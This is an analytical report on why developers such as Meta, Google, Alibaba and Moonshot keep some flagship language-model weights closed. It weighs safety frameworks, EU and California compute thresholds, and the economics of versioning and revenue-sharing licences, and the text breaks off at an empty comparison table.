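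Gemma 4 also did well against much bigger open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* charts scores from Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote them. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 1451, while Mistral Large 3, which has nearly 22 times as many total parameters, scored 1416. Arena measures which answers people like, so it is poor evidence about dangerous capability. Still, someone who knew only the two models' sizes would probably have guessed wrong about which was better.

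### Why Gemma stops at 31 billion parameters

Google says in its launch post that it chose the sizes so the models would run and fine-tune efficiently on devices from Android phones to developers' workstations, and that the two largest models each fit on a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip without compression. At two bytes per parameter, 31 billion parameters take up 62 gigabytes, so they fit. About 40 billion would fill the chip and leave no room for the text the model is working on.

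The launch post gives no safety reason for the ceiling. It says that Gemma goes through the same infrastructure security protocols as Google's closed models, but those protocols protect the models from tampering and have little to do with what users could do with them. In June, Google extended the generation with a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops (Lacombe and Martins, 2026, *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*), as one would expect from a line of models for personal hardware.

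Google may have built a larger Gemma 4 model than those it released. *Release the 124B parent weights... We know you have it*, a user's post on Hugging Face, says that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI researchers, mentioned a mixture-of-experts model with 124 billion parameters around the launch. The mention soon disappeared, and Google's press staff reportedly called it a mistake. In *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?* on Reddit, the user cgs019283 wondered whether Google had held the model back because it beat Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, a paid Google model.

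That was a guess, and Google has not confirmed that it trained such a model. A 124-billion-parameter model would need about 248 gigabytes without compression, or four of the 80-gigabyte chips, so Google could have dropped it for being too big for its intended users. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, though, it would need only 62 gigabytes, the same as the uncompressed 31-billion model. If the model exists, Gemma has a withheld flagship of its own, whether or not Gemini counts as one.

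### One family or two

Gemma and Gemini share methods, which is part of what makes models a family. Google states that Gemma 4 comes from the same research and technology as Gemini 3, and it has trained Gemma models by distillation from larger models.

Whether Google also presents Gemma and Gemini as one line is less clear. The best-known exception to its division between them is Gemini Nano, the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, call the Gemma 4 models "the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano" and promise that software written for Gemma 4 will work on phones with Gemini Nano 4. Google thus builds a Gemini model at the small end of the range from a Gemma one, which makes it natural to see the large Gemini models as the top of the same family.

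The argument that Gemma and Gemini are separate products rests on how Google sells them. They have different names, licences and release schedules, and the launch post describes Gemma as a complement to Gemini that gives developers both "open and proprietary tools". A company can run Gemma on its own workstation, or buy access to Gemini if it wants the strongest model available. Google has also never suggested that it would later release a large Gemini model as a Gemma, whereas Meta promised to open a particular Muse model and then did.

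Google also keeps cheaper Gemini models such as Flash-Lite closed, so even if Gemma and Gemini are one family, Google does not release the weights of every model below a certain size. Like Mistral in February 2024, it has an open range and a paid range that includes lighter models.

How open Google looks depends heavily on which reading is used. If Gemma is a family of its own, Google has published every size it has announced, and its record looks better than Alibaba's. If the family includes Gemini, Google has never opened its flagship, while Alibaba has done so once. The same issue would arise under any rule or voluntary pledge that applied to a developer's "largest model in a family". Alibaba, for example, could comply by selling its next Max model under a new name.

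A model's name doesn't change the risk of releasing it. Someone who downloads Gemma 4 gets the same abilities whether or not Gemini counts as its relative, and the marginal risk depends on what other open models can do. For judging safety, shared methods are therefore a better test of family membership than branding, and by that test Google does withhold its flagship. Grouping the models this way is also useful in practice, because the research that produced a dangerous capability in a large Gemini model may also go into the next Gemma. If a test finds such a capability in Gemini, Google has good reason to check Gemma for it.

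## What safety frameworks and laws say about size

If a developer keeps its largest model closed for safety, the reason should appear in its published rules. Meta and Google each have a safety framework, a document that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Both companies restrict models based on the capabilities found in testing, and neither sets a limit on parameters. Laws in the European Union and California measure scale by training compute. They require tests and documents but don't ban the publication of any model's weights.

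### Meta's thresholds

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sorted models into three risk levels by how much they would help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta could release a moderate-risk model, but it would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and no safeguard could prevent this, the risk was critical and Meta would stop development.

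Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document in April 2026. It keeps the three levels but is less strict about the top one, since Meta may continue developing a critical-risk model if it can keep the catastrophic risks acceptable. A model is now high-risk if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of the attacks or accidents Meta has described in advance. Training compute has two minor roles. It is one of the factors Meta uses to choose which existing models to compare a new one with, and a substantial increase over the last version can require a new safety report.

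The rules for cyberattack are the most specific. Meta first gives the model simple hacking exercises, each with one target and few defences, and allows ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate stays below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Allowing ten attempts makes this limit easier to reach. A model that solves an exercise in 13 percent of single attempts has a 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75 percent, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A model that reaches the limit in any category is provisionally high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it before running harder tests. It keeps the high rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alert. The rating depends on test results rather than size, so a model with 8 billion parameters could be high-risk while one with 2 trillion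 that failed all the harder tests would not be.

How Meta plans to release the model matters much more than its size. For a hosted model, Meta assumes that attackers can only send it prompts, including ones designed to get around its refusals. For open weights, Meta also assumes that attackers can train the model further, and it commits to training the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most they could get out of it. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the framework's standards as the same for open, API and closed releases, but a model that meets them when hosted can fail them when its weights are released. Meta can therefore use the framework to withhold a flagship's weights on safety grounds while still selling access to the model.

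In one case in the Muse family, Meta gave the larger model a higher risk rating. *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the model card for the small open model, rates that model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower, whereas Meta had rated the larger Muse Spark's risk as probably high before safeguards.

The cyber rating, however, rose between two versions of Muse Spark. In April, Meta rated the first version moderate or lower. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could no longer rule out a high rating without safeguards. The success rate on the Cybench hacking exercises had risen from 65.4 to 92.9 percent. Meta built version 1.1 on version 1.0, so further training probably explains the rise better than an increase in size. The new rating was also cautious. On two harder tests, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench, version 1.1 solved under 1 percent of the tasks, while OpenAI's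 GPT-5.5 solved 14.8 and 26.0 percent.

Three months later, Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. That result is hard to reconcile with the July report, in which version 1.1 reached "moderate or lower" only with safeguards. Those safeguards included tracking users' activity over time, which is impossible with downloaded weights. Version 1.2 could still have passed if closer testing showed that the July rating was too pessimistic, or if its trained refusals survived fine-tuning, which would be surprising. The newer framework may also have set a different limit.

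Under the April rules, Meta could not easily have argued that Kimi K3 and other open models had already made the release harmless. The framework covers only catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so its baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. This is stricter than the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.

### Google, Mistral and Alibaba

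Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework defines critical capability levels, which are abilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Google also sets earlier alert thresholds for some warning before a model reaches a critical level. In the first version, scale affected only the testing schedule. Google aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold rise in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

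In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google still offered the model to paying subscribers, with additional safeguards.

Google tests Gemma for some of the same dangers, but less formally. When it launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it often uses thorough tests of its more capable models to help assess less capable ones. Because Gemma 3 had become better at science and mathematics, Google also tested separately whether it could be misused to make harmful substances, and judged the risk to be low. Inferring a small model's safety from tests of a large one is sound only if the small model is weaker than the large one, which can stop being true within a generation. Gemma 4, for example, later matched Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the GPQA Diamond science questions.

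Mistral signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk by the next summit, in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, and Mistral was not among them. Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories with a model that poses systemic risk must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office, but do not have to publish it in full. Mistral may therefore have thresholds that the public has not seen.

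Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments and was not on METR's list. In December 2024 it joined other Chinese companies in voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. These cover practices such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, but do not set a capability level at which a company must keep its weights private.

| Developer | Published safety framework | What triggers a restriction | Role of parameter count |
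|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Since February 2025 | Test results, judged against the planned form of release | None |
| Google | Since May 2024 | Critical capability levels | None |
| Mistral | None on METR's list, December 2025 | Not public | Not public |
| Alibaba | None on METR's list, December 2025 | Not public | Not public |

### Has a threshold ever kept a flagship closed?

As of early December 2026, none of the four developers had publicly said that it withheld a flagship because the model crossed a threshold in a safety framework. Meta has come closest. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. "Security" could mean preventing misuse, protecting trade secrets or protecting an American lead over China.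 Wang was well placed to be more specific because, as chief AI officer, he helps assign each model's risk level under the April framework and can approve its deployment.

Silence about the withheld models does not show that their weights would have been safe to release. Meta designs its tests around the release it has planned, so if executives decide early that a model will stay hosted, Meta does not have to test how it would perform after malicious fine-tuning. The public record would look the same whether Muse Wonder would pass the test for open weights easily or fail it badly. Even if the model passed, Meta would not have to release the weights, because the framework lets it consider other factors in the final decision.

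The silence counts against the idea that frameworks explain the practice. A company that withheld a model's weights because of its own safety rules would have good reason to say so, since that would be the best available proof that the rules constrain it. OpenAI explained its concerns about GPT-2 on the day it withheld the model. A developer might keep quiet to avoid attracting thieves or regulators, but this reason is weaker for Meta, which has already published a finding that Muse Spark might help with biological weapons. Meta would have lost little by adding that this was why it kept the weights.

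### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria that include parameter count, training data, compute, benchmark results and number of users.

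Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, as Kitson notes. None of these duties prevents a developer from publishing weights.

The threshold has matched decisions about release poorly, as Meta's models show. The table applies C ≈ 6ND to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, and to the three Llama 4 models. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1 405B and reports the same total as the formula, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Llama 4 rows repeat the earlier estimates.

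| Model | Weights | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Multiple of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 17 billion | ~40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 17 billion | ~22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.22 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 |

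Llama 3.1 405B is well over the threshold, and Meta published it nine days before the Act entered into force. Meta released the Llama 4 models below the threshold but did not release Behemoth, which is above it. Meta probably did not design the family around European law, because the Llama 4 licence denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its multimodal models, and every Llama 4 model is multimodal. Behemoth's poor performance is enough to explain why Meta did not release it.

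Maverick's place below the line also depends on what regulators count. A recital in the Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in a model's total, and Meta trained Maverick partly on Behemoth's outputs. If Behemoth processed each of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens once, at two operations per active parameter, that took

2 × (288 × 10⁹) × (22 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This alone would put Maverick over the threshold, but it is an upper estimate because Behemoth did not necessarily process every token. Meta also used some of that computation to train Behemoth itself, so a regulator could reasonably decline to count it again for Maverick.

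Developers have mostly not disclosed how many tokens they used to train the large models of 2026. The formula still gives the number of tokens at which each model would reach the threshold, D = 10²⁵ / 6N.

| Model | Weights, early December 2026 | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 95 billion | 17.5 trillion |
| Qwen4-Max | Closed | 71 billion | 23.5 trillion |
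| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 49 billion | 34.0 trillion |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 42 billion | 39.7 trillion |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 31 billion | 53.8 trillion |

Scout and DeepSeek V4-Pro were each trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. If Alibaba used a similar amount, both of its Max models are over the threshold, including the one it released with open weights. Gemma 4 is probably below it.

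Mistral Large 4 could be on either side of the threshold. Mistral used 4,000 chips for about two months, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip would have had to sustain about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second to reach it. That is more than developers usually get from Nvidia's H100 chips but well within the range of the newer Blackwell generation.

### The open-source exemption

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties if they also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that Constantin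 observes includes frontier releases.

A developer therefore gets some relief from paperwork for opening a model below the threshold, but none for opening one above it. This is a reason to keep open models under 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a weak reason to close a larger one, because a hosted model of the same size carries the same duties. The duties to reduce risks and report incidents are a stronger incentive to close it, because a company can meet them more easily for a model on its own servers than for copies it doesn't control.

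Muse Spark Open's licence almost certainly disqualifies it from the exemption already, although Kitson presents Meta's October releases, an open Muse Spark and a closed Muse Wonder, as a strategy that fits the Act. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research, set limits based on the number of users or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Muse Spark Open, Qwen3.8-Max and Mistral Large 4 all require some companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Their developers gave up the exemption to protect revenue, regardless of the models' compute. Models under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and the smaller Qwen models, can benefit from the exemption if they stay below the systemic-risk line.

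The guidelines also exempt most people who modify an open model from these rules. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than about a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than is needed to remove its refusals.

### State law in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Developers of frontier models must report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also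 publish a safety framework and follow it. The law has no exemption for open weights and does not forbid them.

None of the Llama models in the table would count as a frontier model under California law. Even Behemoth used only about half the required compute, by the 6ND estimate. Qwen3.8-Max would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach the compute threshold through pretraining alone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model as well, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. This provision was meant to address the fact that most of the computation behind a distilled model's abilities goes into training the larger model, not into its own training. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought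 the law closer to California's.

California may revise its threshold soon. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models, and he warned that smaller, specialised ones could prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute figure but mainly requires disclosure, so a badly placed threshold does less damage.

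### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so have more potential for harm. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested, and regulators can check the figure against records of chip use. A high threshold spares universities and small companies because they can't afford training runs that large. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

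Results that Meta published with Muse Wonder give this some support. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks it had focused on in later training and on tasks it had not. When the two models scored the same on the first group, Muse Wonder Full did better on the second. Meta attributes this to Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. If so, a larger model may have abilities that its developer did not train for and might not think to test, which is a good reason for regulators to look at scale before they have test results. The comparison does not isolate size, though, since Meta also improved the base model in other ways.

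In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues against relying on compute, mainly because its relationship to capability keeps changing. Better data, distillation and training methods let small models overtake larger ones from a year or two earlier. Users can also improve a finished model by giving it tools or more time to reason, which doesn't count toward its training compute. A fixed threshold will therefore miss dangerous models below it and burden harmless ones above it. Hooker recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

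Events since 2024 have mostly favoured her prediction. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a third of the European threshold and less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which it beat on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. In 2026 Meta reported reaching Maverick's level with less than a tenth of Maverick's compute, which would be under 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the largest open models of the year, comes to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the pretraining formula. Later training that added about 3 percent more compute would put it over the European threshold, so its developer could not tell from the pretraining formula alone which side it was on.

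Most of this evidence concerns thresholds that alone decide how a model is treated. Heim and Koessler can accept it and still defend compute as a filter, provided that regulators update the threshold and can also scrutinise models below it, as the AI Act allows. Their position is harder to defend for specialised models. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by an agency of the US Department of Commerce, considers tools that help scientists design DNA sequences or new organisms. Few of these tools had reached the report's threshold of 10 billion parameters for general models, but NTIA thought that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" deserved the same attention. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had addressed this problem with two reporting thresholds, 10²⁶ operations for general models and 10²³ for those trained mainly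 on biological sequences.

A developer could not use even a well-placed threshold to decide which model in a family to close. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max are probably both above the European threshold, so European regulators would ask for the same tests on each. The developer would have to justify closing one and opening the other with the results of those tests.

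## Commercial reasons, and how to tell them from safety reasons

None of the four developers has publicly tied a closed flagship to a safety test, and all four sell access to models, so income is the obvious alternative explanation. Economists showed long ago how a company can profit from selling a weaker version of its product alongside the full one. Their results help show when keeping the largest model closed is profitable, when it stops being profitable, and what an outsider would expect to see in each case.

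### Selling two versions

Versioning means offering a product in several qualities so that customers sort themselves by how much they will pay. In *Versioning*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) imagine a company that sells information either immediately or after a delay. It has 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones.

| Value to each customer | Impatient (40) | Patient (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate information | $100 | $50 |
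| Delayed information | $40 | $30 |

If the company sells only the immediate version, its best price is $50. Everyone buys, and it earns $5,000. If it could recognise the impatient customers, it would charge them $100 and the others $50, and earn $7,000. It usually can't tell them apart, so it offers both versions and lets people choose.

Prices of $100 and $30 would fail because impatient customers would buy the delayed information. It is worth $40 to them, so they gain $10 by buying it for $30, whereas they gain nothing by paying $100 for immediate information worth $100. The company can therefore charge them no more than $90 for immediate information, and it earns 40 × $90 + 60 × $30 = $5,400.

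Selling the second version raises profit because patient customers still get 60 percent of the full value from delayed information, while impatient ones get only 40 percent. McAfee (2007) proves in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that if both versions cost the same to supply and every customer values the weaker one at the same fraction of the full one, selling the weaker one never raises profit. The ideal weaker version is almost as good as the full one for undemanding customers and of little use to demanding ones. Small language models come fairly close to this. They can tidy up an email about as well as a flagship model, but they are noticeably worse as agents that work on a company's software for a day.

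Some manufacturers make the cheaper version of a product by disabling part of the finished one. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes many instances and shows that the practice can leave the seller and all the buyers better off. McAfee gives the example of a cheap Sharp DVD player that could play European discs, although a plastic cover on the remote control hid the necessary button. The player is recognisable as a damaged good because Sharp saved nothing by hiding the button. A small model is not a damaged good, because it is cheaper to run. The open version of Qwen3.8-Max is a better candidate, since Alibaba left out image input that it had already built for the hosted version.

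### Why developers give the small model away

Versioning explains why a developer would sell a cheaper model, but not why it would give one away. Suppose the company in the example gives away the delayed information. Impatient customers now get $40 of value for free, so they will pay at most $60 for the immediate version. The company earns 40 × $60 = $2,400, less than half of what it earned from a single version. A developer that publishes its small models must therefore expect some other benefit.

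The developer may have little to lose by releasing its smaller models. Once other developers have published good small models, customers have a free alternative even if this developer keeps its own closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace where the use of open and closed models shifts with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that they compete for the same customers.

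A free model can also raise demand for something the developer sells. Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one increases sales of the other, as with printers and ink. Running a model requires chips, and Fortune (2026) notes that companies that use open models have to rent them through cloud providers. Alibaba, which is a cloud provider, used to charge developers who ran its models on its cloud, while those who used their own data centres mostly paid nothing, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026).

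This reasoning does not obviously favour closing the largest model. A larger model needs more rented hardware, so publishing it should bring in more hosting business. But customers can take published weights to a competing cloud. If Alibaba hosted a fifth of an open model's users, it would collect a fifth of the hosting revenue, whereas it collects all the revenue from a closed model.

Developers also publish models to become known. Moonshot AI kept its first Kimi model closed and, according to the newsletter Interconnected, opened later generations because the first attracted so little interest. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) calls such approaches "strategic market openness" and notes that when a large company releases only lightweight or older models, their range of applications may be limited. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) treats openness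 as a matter of degree and a partly open release as one way to compete. Both works help explain the incentives, but neither measures what Meta, Alibaba, Mistral or Google gained from its releases.

### What a closed flagship can earn

Suppose a customer values a developer's flagship at 100 and its free small model at 60. The customer will buy access to the flagship at price p only if

100 − p ≥ 60,

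so the developer can charge at most 40. (Free weights still cost something to run. If running the small model costs the customer 5, its net value is 55 and the limit rises to 45.) If hosting the flagship costs the developer 10 per customer, its margin is 30.

A rival then publishes an equally good flagship, and several companies begin to host it at the same cost of 10. Each can win customers by undercutting the others, so the price falls towards 10. At that price the customer gains 90 from the rival's model and will pay no more than 10 for the closed one. In general,

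highest price = V − S,

where V is the value of the closed flagship to the customer and S is what the customer would gain from the best alternative.

| Best alternative | Customer's gain from it | Highest price for the flagship | Developer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Free small model | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Open rival worth 90, hosted for 10 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| Equal open rival, hosted for 10 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
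| Equal open rival, but this developer's own cost is only 6 | 90 | 10 | 4 |

If an open rival is equally good and costs are equal, the developer loses nothing by publishing its weights. Even a modest benefit, such as publicity, could then change its decision, although the model's dangers haven't changed. The exception is the last row, where the developer can run its model more cheaply than others. Publishing would eliminate that advantage and the margin it provides, because competitors could then run the same efficient model.

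Actual prices seem to fall more slowly than this. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026) noted the same day that seven companies already offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, mostly at Moonshot's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. About a month later, 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* still described prices as unusually similar, with a few hosts such as DigitalOcean slightly cheaper. It found no evidence that Moonshot had fixed the prices.

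Most hosts probably charged well above their costs for Kimi K3. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba charged overseas customers $6 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Max. Kimi K3 has 103 billion active parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion. If Alibaba covers its costs at $6, scaling by active parameters suggests that a host could run Kimi K3 for about $6.50 per million output tokens, less than half of what most hosts charged. This estimate would be too low if Alibaba sells at a loss or has much cheaper hardware than the hosts.

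### The cost of serving a very large model

Serving a model with trillions of parameters takes a lot of hardware. Few customers can run such a model themselves, so publishing it gives away less business than publishing a medium-sized one. If the developer keeps the model closed but doesn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wants it, it loses sales by being the only supplier.

Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after the launch of Kimi K3, according to Interconnected. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that publishing weights lets a company use hardware that others have already built. Customers can use Kimi K3 on an American cloud without Moonshot having to buy chips for them.

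Google and Meta have their own large data centres and need this help less. Alibaba is in between. It faces the same export controls as Moonshot, but it has a large cloud business and a chip-making unit, and plans 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 (Сизов (2026), *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article). Its costs could therefore favour either choice.

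### Licences that charge the hosts

A developer can also publish its flagship and make hosting companies pay for it. The Kimi K3 licence, quoted by Willison, does this for companies that sell access to models and that, with their affiliates, have taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. They must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company exceeds it. A company that runs Kimi K3 for its own staff pays nothing. The licence for the previous generation, Kimi K2, only required large businesses to display the model's name.

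The threshold determines only who has to negotiate, not the price. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (August 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot wanted up to 30 percent of what the three American companies would earn from Kimi K3 services. The talks were at an early stage.

Such a licence avoids the problem in Shapiro and Varian's example, where the company needed a delayed version only because it could not tell which customers would pay more. Hosting companies are few and advertise what they sell, so a developer can identify and charge them while letting everyone else use the model for free, without holding back the best version. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) likewise treats a model's openness and the fee for using it as separate variables in its mathematical model.

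How much a developer earns this way depends on competition. A host with costs of 10 that pays a share r of its revenue to the developer breaks even at

p = 10 / (1 − r).

If the developer takes 30 percent of the price, the host must charge 14.3 and pays the developer 4.3. The closed flagship in the earlier example brought in 30 per customer, seven times as much. A developer with no equal rival and plenty of chips should therefore keep its flagship closed unless publishing it would bring in at least seven times as many customers. If hosts managed to keep the price at 40, the developer would receive 12 per customer, and publishing would need to bring in only two and a half times as many customers.

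The comparison changes if a rival has published an equal model under the same licence. Customers can then get the rival's model for 14.3, so a closed flagship can't sell for more than that. After hosting costs of 10, its developer keeps 4.3 per customer. It would earn as much per customer by publishing the weights and charging the same share, without having to buy the chips for hosting.

These licences have practical weaknesses. 华尔街见闻 reports that Moonshot and the large cloud companies had not settled which revenue to count, what usage data Moonshot would receive or how to audit token sales, although some smaller clouds had already signed. Interconnected also points to the legal risk that American officials, who might struggle to forbid companies to use a file they have downloaded, could more easily block a contract with a Chinese developer.

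Meta and Alibaba now use revenue thresholds too, and Mistral requires an agreement from every company that sells access to Large 4. None of these terms makes misuse harder. A developer that publishes its flagship under such a licence has found a way to protect its income without closing the model, and has evidently decided that any safety concerns do not justify closing it.

### Whether Kimi K3 pushed Alibaba

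Alibaba opened a Max model for the first time within a month of Kimi K3's launch.

| 2026 | Moonshot | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Launches Kimi K3 and promises the weights | |
| Days later | | Previews Qwen3.8 and promises the weights |
| 27 July | Publishes the weights of Kimi K3 | |
| 3 August | | Launches Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted model |
| 12–13 August | | Publishes the weights of Qwen3.8-Max |
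| 24 October | Launches Kimi K3.1 Pro and promises the weights by 4 November | |
| November | Publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | |
| 16 November | | Launches Qwen4-Max with closed weights |

The dates are well documented, but we can only infer that Kimi K3 caused Alibaba's decision. The licence supports this inference, because Alibaba was apparently watching Moonshot's terms closely. On 7 August 凤凰网 relayed a Reuters report that Alibaba planned to ask large users of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of revenue, much as Moonshot did, and had not yet settled the percentage. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes Alibaba as having "answered" Kimi K3, but Alibaba did not say so itself.

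Training a model with 2.4 trillion parameters takes more than a few days, so Kimi K3 could have influenced only whether Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max, and Alibaba may have planned to publish it anyway.

At the November launch, Alibaba again faced a strong open rival. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and the British government's AI Security Institute confirms that they came out that month (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Stan gives Kimi K3.1 67.2 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba reported beating Kimi K3.1 Pro on other coding tests. If a strong open rival were enough to make Alibaba publish, it should have published Qwen4-Max too.

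Lower running costs might explain the difference. Alibaba charges $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, a quarter less than for Qwen3.8-Max, and the new model also has a quarter fewer active parameters. Kimi K3 cost $15 at launch, so a 30 percent share of its price would equal Alibaba's whole price. Alibaba may be like the developer with a hosting cost of 6, which can still earn a margin against an open rival but would lose it by publishing its weights. This too is an inference, since Alibaba does not disclose its costs.

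Safety is the other possible reason, since there was concern that autumn about cyberattacks using open-weight models. But AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot responded to the same concern by reducing its model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Alibaba could have done the same, but it may have considered that insufficient or had no plan to publish.

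### What each motive predicts

A developer concerned about safety might close every model above a certain size, or close those that show dangerous capabilities in tests. These two policies have different consequences.

| | Safety, judged by size | Safety, judged by tests | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hosted access? | Monitored or vetted users, or nobody | The same, with tighter limits for greater dangers | Anyone who pays |
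| Does the decision follow a capability test? | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Does it reverse when a rival publishes an equal model? | No | Only if the rival matches the dangerous abilities | Often, because the price falls |
| Are models of equal size treated alike? | Yes | Only if their test results are alike | No, the one that sells best stays closed |
| What reasons does the developer give? | Size | A named danger and a test result | Customers, costs, competition or nothing |

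Hosted access is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because a developer worried about misuse may still sell a monitored service to the public. The question that best separates the two motives is whether the developer tested the model's capabilities before deciding to keep it closed.

| Developer and closed model | Hosted access | Followed a test? | Reversed after a rival's release? | Equal sizes alike? | Reasons for closing | Best fit |
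|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
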